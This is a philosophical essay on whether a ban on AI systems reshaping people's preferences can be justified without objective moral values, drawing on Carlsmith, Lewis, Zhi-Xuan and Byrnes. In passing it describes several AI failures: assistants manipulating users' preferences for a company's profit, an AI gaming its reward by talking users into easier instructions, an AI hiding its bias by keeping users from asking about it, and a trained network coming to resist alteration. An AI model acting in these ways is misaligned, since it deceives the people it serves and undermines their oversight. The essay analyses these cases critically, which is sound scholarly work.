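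Suppose Ines's three-year-old niece, Clara, has a toy that tells stories written by an AI. Almost any story will affect what she comes to want in some way, so a ban on AI shaping her preferences amounts to a ban on the toy. Her parents, nursery and television would still shape what she wants.

We might protect Clara for the sake of the adult she will become. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a "right to an open future", which keeps important choices available until they are old enough to make them. An error theorist can't accept this as a moral fact, but could recommend a similar rule to people who want children to have such choices. Millum argues that the right would not rule out shaping children's preferences, because it protects in advance the rights a child will have as an adult, and those rights don't forbid others from influencing what she wants.

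Millum also doubts that the choices of a future adult can bind anyone today. If Amitabh says today that Bailu may borrow his pen, she has his permission, even if he refused yesterday and would refuse again tomorrow. Permission depends on what a person decides now, and Clara can't yet decide whether an AI may shape her.

Millum does object to brainwashing a child so that she can't think for herself, because this impedes her capacity for autonomy. But an AI could respect that limit and still strongly influence who Clara becomes. It could raise her to be a thoughtful campaigner or a thoughtful houseplant lover, and she might be glad of her upbringing either way.

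### People who don't exist yet

Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who will want only paperclips. Someone can divert it towards another button that will create Bob, who will love joy and beauty. (These are not the Alice and Bob of the earlier examples.) Diverting the boulder determines the new person's values, but it is very different from breaking into Alice's house while she sleeps and altering her brain to make her love joy. An Alice who already exists doesn't want her brain altered, whereas an Alice who is never created has no wishes to violate, and Bob is very glad to exist.

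Carlsmith also denies that Bob is less free because someone chose him for his values. Suppose Bob's creator gives him a machine that can make either joy or paperclips, knowing that Bob will make joy. Bob can think for as long as he likes, nobody forces him to choose joy, and he chooses it because he loves it more.

The argument for a ban protects the preferences a person holds before the shaping, and Bob has none. This is a large gap because Carlsmith, following Parfit, thinks our influence on future generations almost always affects which people will exist. A dictator could fill the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. The copies would have lost no earlier values and would approve of the ones they had. Carlsmith thinks this could still be tyranny, though asking the copies would not show that it was.

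Carlsmith doesn't claim that the contrast between Alice and Bob settles the ethics of creating people. He says in a note that the contrast depends on treating completely changing someone, which resembles killing her, as very different from never creating her, and that Parfit showed how hard it is to build an ethics on such distinctions. It can also be hard to tell the two cases apart. Carlsmith gives the example of AI training, in which engineers repeatedly adjust a single network. At some point the network may come to have values and not want anyone to alter them, and from then on, adjusting it is like changing Alice. Clara's upbringing is similar, because the toy starts by helping to create her point of view and ends up altering it, with no clear boundary between the two.

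### Other people's preferences

Clara's parents may not want a toy to influence her religion or politics. These are actual preferences, so an error theorist can appeal to them on her behalf. Likewise, living people can object to a future full of loyal copies. But this protection lasts only as long as someone cares and can act on it, so it ends once only the copies remain, because none of them object.

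This protection also depends on what the other people want. If Clara's parents ask the toy to make her devout, or eager to take over the family shop, their preferences count in favour of shaping her. Feinberg, in a passage Millum quotes, expects parents to make every reasonable effort to pass on their values. Tomas's wife may like him as he is, but the factory workers would rather he lost interest in the river.

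Carlsmith gives an example in which other people's wishes seem to justify changing someone. A Nazi is about to kill five children, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him with a dart that will make him permanently kind. He would never agree to this, but Carlsmith thinks it is permissible to shoot. Carlsmith takes a very different view of using such a dart on a law-abiding neighbour who spends her days stacking boxes of paperclips in her yard. Simply adding up preferences can justify shooting the Nazi, because the children want to live, but it would also require shooting the neighbour with the dart if enough people disliked her hobby.

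### What the person would want on reflection

Tomas might mind being changed if he understood what it involved. One could therefore protect the preferences he would have if he were better informed. But those preferences are hypothetical, so it isn't obvious that they can supply an internal ground.

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) discusses a similar problem for theories on which something is good for a person because she desires it. Many of these theories count only the desires she would have if she were fully informed. The philosopher David Enoch objected that these theories have no good reason for this restriction. We keep a watch's battery charged because there is a correct time for it to show. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, a fresh battery would not make it more accurate. Likewise, if desires make things good, there is no independent answer that better-informed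 desires could get closer to.

Sobel replies that information lets a person know what her options would be like. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it, even though he would love it if he tried it. A careful test of someone's favourite ice cream would cleanse her palate between flavours, so that traces of the last one didn't affect her judgment of the next. The tester doesn't need to believe that one flavour is objectively best.

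This reply works well for ice cream but less well for preference shaping. Tomas would have to live as a houseplant lover to find out what that life is like, and doing so would change the preferences he was using to judge it. He could not then restore his original preferences. He could instead read a description of that life, but his reaction might depend on who wrote it.

Informed preferences can still have internal authority over people who want to be guided by them, as many do when they ask a doctor what they would choose if they knew more. Tomas may not want that guidance, or he may reflect carefully and still not mind having his preferences changed. Clara may have no single set of reflective preferences to discover, because she may grow up to endorse, on reflection, whichever stories the toy tells her. A future person's reflective preferences likewise depend on which person comes to exist.

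### Caution when nobody knows

An assistant with a new user often won't know whether she minds having her preferences changed. It could leave them alone until it finds out. If she would have welcomed the change, waiting delays it by a few weeks. If she would have minded, going ahead could be a permanent mistake, because her new preferences might make her unwilling to go back. An error theorist can defend this default as a guess about the user's actual preferences, based on what most people want. The default doesn't protect Tomas, who has told the assistant that he doesn't mind.

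Kanwal and Tran's limits on influence are a less strict form of caution, since they allow some change. When an AI can't observe someone's preferences directly, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing what she would choose in a fixed situation with and without the AI's influence. Suppose Clara would choose drawing 50 percent of the time, puzzles 30 percent and television 20 percent without the toy, but drawing 20 percent, puzzles 30 percent and television 50 percent with it. On one simple measure, the toy has shifted 30 percent of her choices.

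Whether 30 percent is too much depends on the baseline, and Kanwal and Tran say the right baseline depends on a person's culture and stage of development. A three-year-old's preferences change quickly whatever happens. Without the toy, Clara might watch more television or spend more time with her parents, and her own preferences don't favour either as the baseline. Feinberg thought an ideally neutral state would expose a child to "the largest and most random possible assortment of influences". That would prevent any one influence from dominating, but Clara hasn't expressed a preference for random influences either.

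The assistant is cautious with the new user because she may have a preference it doesn't know about. Clara may have no such preference, so a guess about what she wants can't justify leaving her alone. Carlsmith argues more generally that declining to shape people's values has no special authority. If we don't deliberately shape the values of future people, chance, natural selection and the side effects of other decisions will shape them instead, or people with fewer scruples will.

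### One rule for everyone

If most people don't want an AI to shape them without permission, they might agree on a rule that covers everyone, including those who don't mind. The rule would still rest on actual preferences, though not those of everyone it protected. Ines, who minds, has her own reason to want the rule to cover Tomas, who doesn't. If it exempted people who don't mind, an AI could get around it by making people stop minding. She would also be safer if companies had to get every user's permission, because they couldn't simply claim that some users were indifferent.

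A consent rule burdens Tomas very little, since he only has to answer a question before the assistant changes him. It also lets Vera have her craving removed. A universal ban would be harder on both of them, and Ines doesn't need one because the consent rule protects her from changes she would refuse.

Clara can't consent, so the rule must either name someone to consent for her or forbid AI from shaping young children's preferences at all. Either version can be justified by what adults want for children. But if most adults wanted AI to give their children particular values, the same reasoning would support a rule allowing that.

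A ban on preference shaping would cover people who don't exist yet only if it lasted, and then the ban itself would influence them. Lewis feared that a single generation would gain the power to determine the values of all later ones. Carlsmith observes that even if the whole world made such a decision democratically, the participants would be far fewer than the people it later affected. People who grew up under the ban would probably approve of it, partly because their parents had taught them to.

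## Does the argument do without objective value?

Suppose Ines and most of her neighbours want a ban on preference shaping, but Lena, who runs the company that makes the assistant, doesn't. Lena earns money from every customer who takes up houseplants, and she has no wish to serve the preferences her customers had before. Ines might tell Lena that people want a ban and will act to get one. Or she might say that the ban is justified, so Lena should obey it regardless of what she wants. An error theorist can easily make the first claim, but may not be able to make the second.

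### Wanting a ban and justifying one

Nobody in this story needs to believe in objective value. Polls and elections can test whether people want a ban, and Ines can campaign for one as she does for the river. If shaping a customer earns Lena $12 a month and the law adds an expected fine of $20, her wish for money is enough to give her a reason to stop.

But Lena's reason disappears if she finds a way to avoid the fine. The instrumental "should" in the argument's conclusion never applied to her. Most defenders of a ban want to say that she should leave her customers' preferences alone even if nobody could catch her. An error theorist can dislike what Lena is doing and try to stop it, but can't say that Lena is making a mistake.

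The essay *Subjectivism and moral authority* compares such a conflict to a fight between Clippy, an AI that maximises paperclips, and Staply, an AI that maximises staples. Each side may think itself righteous, but nothing outside the two of them favours either. Mackie, the error theorist, accepted that this lack of outside support matters. He says, in a passage reproduced on the quotation page *J. L. Mackie*, that people might care about things in just the same way with or without objective values, but that only a world with objective values contains "something that backs up and validates some of the subjective concern".

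For many purposes, it is enough that people want a ban. Laws against theft restrain people who see nothing wrong with stealing, and a justification alone wouldn't physically stop Lena. A justification would matter more to her engineers if they want to do the right thing and ask whether they should build what she has ordered. An error theorist can tell them what their customers want and ask whether they care about it, but has no further argument if they don't.

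### Who makes the hidden choices?

Anyone making the argument also has to specify whose preferences count, at what time, with what priority and against what baseline, and how an AI should treat people who have expressed no view. If people's actual preferences could settle all these questions, the justification for the ban would rest entirely on those preferences.

| Choice | What actual preferences can settle | What remains |
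|---|---|---|
| Whose preferences count | What a given group of people wants | Who belongs to the group |
| At what time | What the people deciding today want | Why today's decision should bind those who later disagree |
| With what priority | Which of her preferences a person wants to prevail | Why that wish should prevail over her other wishes |
| Against what baseline | Which comparison a person cares about, if she has a view | What to use if she has no view, or if the AI gave her one |
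| How to treat silence | What other people want for those who are silent | What to do for the silent if nobody else cares |

Suppose 100 people live in Ines's town, and the 200 factory workers live in the next one. Someone proposes a vote on whether the workers' preferences should count, and everyone votes for their own side. If only the townspeople vote, the workers lose by 100 to 0. If all 300 people vote, the workers win by 200 to 100. Each result matches the list of voters chosen beforehand, so a vote can't settle who should be on the list.

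In *The Abolition of Man*, Lewis (1944) argued that attempts to base morality on instinct are circular in a similar way. Instincts conflict, so someone who thinks the instinct to preserve the species should take priority needs a "rule of precedence". That instinct can't supply the rule, because it is one of the instincts being ranked. Calling it the "deepest" instinct doesn't help. If "deepest" means that the instinct should take priority, calling it that is already a value judgement. If it means that the instinct is strong or widespread, that doesn't show that we should obey it. Anyone who says that Ines's second-order preferences should come first because they are "deeper" than her other wishes faces the same dilemma.

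The choice of baseline seems more factual, since it concerns what would have happened without the AI, but there may be several things that could have happened. Suppose Ines would want to campaign for 10 hours a week if she spent her evenings with friends, and for 6 if she spent them watching television. With the assistant, she wants to campaign for 8. The assistant has weakened her concern by 2 hours compared with evenings with friends, and strengthened it by 2 compared with evenings watching television. Even if someone could work out which kind of evening was more likely, Ines might care more about the comparison with evenings with friends. If she has never thought about which comparison matters, her preferences don't determine a baseline.

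A designer can end these circles by stipulating rules, for example that everyone counts equally and that silence means refusal. She has then adopted values, in the ordinary sense that she favours some ways of treating people over others and will build machines accordingly. She doesn't have to believe that her choices are correct independently of what anyone thinks. The argument therefore needs values, including some that are the designer's rather than Ines's, but they don't have to be objective.

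Designers are people too, so their choices also count as preferences that people actually have. But relying on those preferences changes the argument considerably, because it began with what everyone wants for themselves and now also depends on what a few people want for everyone else.

### Lewis and the Conditioners

Lewis thought this kind of power was tyranny unless objective value constrained it. He found in many traditions the idea that some attitudes are true to the way things are and others are false to it, and he used the Chinese word "Tao" for this idea. His example is a Roman father who tells his son that it is sweet and seemly to die for one's country. If the father believes this, he is passing on a standard he thinks binds them both. A teacher who doesn't believe it, but finds brave young men useful, is producing a feeling in them for his own purposes.

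Lewis then imagined "Conditioners" who have the science to give all later generations whatever values they choose. They can't ask what duty requires, because they must also decide whether people will go on having a sense of duty. He considered whether they might say, "This is what we happen to like", and arrange for people to have more of it. He answered that people don't all like the same things, and that the Conditioners have no reason to work hard so that others can have what they like. Errol's substitution didn't supply that reason either.

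Lewis thinks that once the Conditioners have given up objective value, only their own impulses can move them. He concludes that objective value is necessary for "a rule which is not tyranny or an obedience which is not slavery". This conclusion would count against the ban as well as the shaping, because legislators who reject objective value and forbid Lena's business would also be imposing what they happen to like, both on her and on the children who grow up under the law.

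Carlsmith objects that Lewis hasn't given a reason to believe in objective value. Even if all influence would be tyranny without it, that wouldn't show that it exists. And if it doesn't exist, believing in it wouldn't help, since a tyrant who wrongly thinks he is legitimate is still a tyrant, and is less likely to notice that he is one. Carlsmith also thinks Lewis uses "tyranny" too broadly. On Lewis's usage, if objective value doesn't exist, the Roman father is a tyrant whatever he teaches his son, and so are friends and artists who change what other people care about. But consent and the means of influence can still distinguish better from worse ways of affecting someone, as Carlsmith argues in the case of adults.

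Carlsmith also answers the charge that the Conditioners would have nothing to guide them. Suppose someone could make herself love rocks and cruelty instead of joy. She can refuse because she loves joy now and doesn't want a world of rocks and cruelty. In a note, he adds that she isn't using her love of joy to judge itself, because she is using her present love to choose between two loves she might have in future. A realistic agent reasons this way when it judges a change of goals by the goals it already has. This shows that people who reject objective value can make decisions without confusion, but Lena can reason the same way from her present love of money.

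Carlsmith concedes that Lewis has found a serious difficulty about moral argument. If an AI wants only paperclips, a person can help it work out how to make more of them without changing what it ultimately wants. But if the person tries to persuade it to value happiness instead, she seems to be altering its mind to suit her own preferences. A believer in objective value can say that she is helping it see the truth. Without objective value, it is harder to explain how open argument about final values differs in kind from conditioning. Ines's process preference permits open argument and forbids conditioning, but an error theorist may be able to say only that Ines cares about the difference.

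Objective value wouldn't automatically support a ban, though. Someone who knew the true values might be tempted to instill them in everybody. Carlsmith remarks that Christians needn't endorse inquisitions, and that the process would still matter even if there were True Values. A realist who wants a ban therefore needs an objective claim about how people may change one another, in addition to the claim that some preferences are objectively better than others.

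### The reasons behind a preference

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question the argument's starting point in another way. They think preferences are not "normatively basic", because people construct them from their values and reasons for acting. The usual theory of rational choice covers how to satisfy preferences, but not which preferences to have. It can't be used to decide, for example, whether a democracy should give up some equality for efficiency.

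If someone asked Ines why her assistant shouldn't make her stop caring about the river, she would probably talk about the fish and the people who swim there rather than her preference for keeping her preferences. The argument for a ban relies only on the fact that she has the preference, not on her reasons for it. This makes it harder to choose between the earlier Ines and the later one, since each has a preference. If their reasons also counted, it might matter that the later Ines had stopped caring because of a false report that the river was clean.

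An error theorist can accept much of this, because she has no objection to correcting false beliefs about rivers. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that some changes in preference don't make a person better informed. If Ines already knows all the facts and comes to care more about houseplants, her new preferences are no better informed than her old ones. Protecting her from the wrong kind of change then requires distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate changes of value.

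Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find the same gap when an AI has to compare people. If one person's refusal to wear a mask spares him some inconvenience but makes another severely ill, most of us would give more weight to the illness. They don't deny that such comparisons are possible, but they say each needs a justification that utility theory can't provide. This applies to the sum comparing a tenth of a point for each factory worker with Ines's dislike of being changed.

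"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" argues that AI systems should follow standards suited to their roles, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on, rather than start from preferences. Its example is an AI that could generate copyrighted stories. Most users might say they would enjoy it, but one could still give copyright holders a veto, either because mutual respect requires it or because everyone would prefer such a policy if they understood its benefits and drawbacks.

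A ban on hidden influence could be a standard of this kind for AI assistants. It wouldn't need objective value, because people could adopt it by agreement. But somebody would still have to decide who takes part in the negotiation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a good assistant lets a person's values change through "normatively acceptable forms" of exploration, reflection and even drift, so the negotiators would also have to decide which forms are acceptable.

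### Where ordinary influence ends

The definition of preference shaping includes telling Ines that the town's water treatment plant is about to close, if the news makes her want to campaign harder. A ban on everything it covers would forbid most useful answers. A narrower ban has to separate shaping from ordinary influence. Otherwise, Lena could avoid the ban by calling everything her assistant does "advice".

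Byrnes (2026), an AI safety researcher, doubts that anyone can draw this line precisely enough for a machine to follow it. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he argues that our ordinary idea of manipulation depends on a mistaken picture of free will, in which a person's will has no earlier causes. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and she presses it, we trace the action to Bob's will instead of hers. But everything people want has causes, including their biology and surroundings. The better an AI can predict how people respond to those causes, the less use it may have for the idea of a will that it must not bypass.

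He adds that people tend to call influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't. He considers several ways an AI might tell the two apart.

| Proposed test | Byrnes's objection |
|---|---|
| Compare what the person wants with what she would want if the AI did nothing | True information also changes what people want |
| Compare it with what she would conclude after unlimited reflection | Reflection may have no single result, and he doesn't know how to train an AI to care about it |
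| Require the AI to have no aim concerning what she ends up wanting | An AI can't explain something difficult well unless it cares whether she understands, and her beliefs affect her desires |
| Minimise the AI's impact | Good advice can have as large an impact as manipulation |
| Rely on human judgements of what is acceptable | The AI could gradually shift those judgements |

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer a more formal version of the third test. They consider an AI whose task depends on its context, such as the instructions its user gives it. Suppose it scores a whole course of events by

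U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T)

where sₜ is the state of the world at time t, cₜ is the context, and R is the reward for being in that state in that context. The AI then has a reason to talk its user into giving it easier instructions, just as Ines's assistant had a reason to make her preferences easier to satisfy. The suggested remedy is to let the AI compare two courses of events only if their contexts change in the same way at the same times. It would treat all other pairs as incomparable.

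One could extend this to Ines by letting cₜ stand for her preferences at time t. Her assistant could then compare two ways of restoring the river, but it couldn't rank a future in which she loves houseplants above one in which she campaigns, so it would have no reason to steer her towards either. No designer would have to say which was better. But the assistant would also have no reason to avoid changing her by accident. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it remains unclear how to build such an AI at scale, and Byrnes's worry about explanations would still apply.

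Several people who commented on Byrnes's post found him too pessimistic. One argued that some cases are clear, since influence that someone consents to can be therapy or coaching. Another replied that people sometimes consent to coaching and later feel that the coach manipulated them. A third defined deception without mentioning free will, as one party giving another false beliefs, which the second then acts on in a way that serves the first. A ban could use this definition, but it wouldn't stop an assistant from changing Ines with carefully selected true stories.

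Another suggestion was to let users decide which preference shaping is acceptable. If asked, an AI that liked pink ponies would have to admit that it kept presenting futures with ponies favorably, and its user could tell it to stop. A critic answered that an AI that wanted ponies badly enough might keep users from asking.

One commenter sketched a proposal from the research group ARC, in which an AI considers all the future versions of a person that its actions could produce and acts only if those versions would, on the whole, approve. Suppose a certain experience would move someone 1 point towards preferring cats to dogs, and no experience would move her the other way. If the AI gives equal weight to the futures with and without this experience, she ends up half a point closer to cats. If it gives the future with the experience a weight of only 10 percent, because the experience is so strange,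 she ends up a tenth of a point closer. Her present preferences don't determine which weights to use, so the designer has to choose those too.

A ban could still work if its limit on influence were only roughly defined. Courts apply words such as "reasonable" without an exact definition, and an error theorist can accept a conventional limit on influence just as she accepts a speed limit. A rough limit is more of a problem with an AI that gains from shaping people, because it will look for the most effective influence the limit allows. That is a reason to make the limit precise or to remove the AI's incentive. Objective value wouldn't solve this problem, since someone could be certain that manipulation is objectively wrong and still be unable to define it for a machine.

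### Values that nobody thinks are objective

The error theorist has a good reply to the complaint that her argument contains hidden values. In a text reprinted in LibreTexts' *JL Mackie*, Mackie separates first-order moral views, which take a practical stand, from second-order views about the status of moral values. He says the two are "completely independent", so someone can doubt that values are objective and still have strong views about how to behave. A strict error theorist would have to express those views as attitudes, as Errol does, but she can still firmly oppose hidden influence and work to prevent it.

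Premise 1 already depends on such an attitude, since a designer who builds machines to satisfy people's preferences has decided to care about what people want. A critic who accepts that commitment can't object to counting everyone equally and treating silence as refusal merely because these are commitments too.

However, this reply makes the original argument less important. If designers can adopt values, they can adopt a rule against hidden influence directly, without showing that people prefer not to have their preferences changed. The rule would protect Tomas, who doesn't mind being changed, and Clara, who is too young to have a view. People's preferences would still help, because a rule that most people want is easier to pass and enforce. Those preferences would also matter to a designer who didn't want to impose a taste only she had. But another designer could adopt the value that people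 should be easy to please, and the error theorist couldn't say that he had got anything wrong.

### The realist's answer

Realists, who believe in objective moral facts, can say that the second designer is mistaken. David Enoch, a realist, argues in *How Objectivity Matters* that denying objective moral facts has implausible implications for how people should handle conflicts. A review of *Taking Morality Seriously* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates his argument with two people who prefer different restaurants. It seems reasonable for them to flip a coin or take turns, because neither person's preference deserves more weight. But in a moral dispute, it often seems right to stand one's ground. Enoch thinks that if moral disputes were only clashes of preference, we would have to compromise in them too.

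If he is right, Ines and Lena should perhaps flip a coin to decide whether the assistant may change Ines. Most people who want a ban would find that absurd. An error theorist can reply that the demand for impartiality is itself a moral principle and therefore untrue, so Ines has no duty to compromise. But then Lena has no such duty either, and the result depends on which of them has more power. The error theorist could instead appeal to everyone's combined preferences, which might favour Ines so strongly that no coin flip would be needed. That would protect Ines only if enough people sided with her and Lena cared about the total.

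A realist can also ask why anyone would prefer argument to hidden influence. Someone who wants clinical trials, not advertisements, to change her opinion of a drug wants this because trials are more likely to be right. If there were no truth about what to value, it would be less clear why argument was a better way to change one's values. An error theorist can reply that many arguments about values depend on ordinary facts, such as what the fish need, and that people may also like to understand what is happening to them. But some people probably prefer argument because they think it leads to moral truth. An error theorist who uses their preference to support a ban must also say that they are mistaken about this.

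The realist still has to show that the moral facts condemn preference shaping, and even then Lena may not care. She could accept that she was acting wrongly and keep selling houseplants. Her engineers could still refuse to help because it was wrong, and a realist could tell them that this was true.
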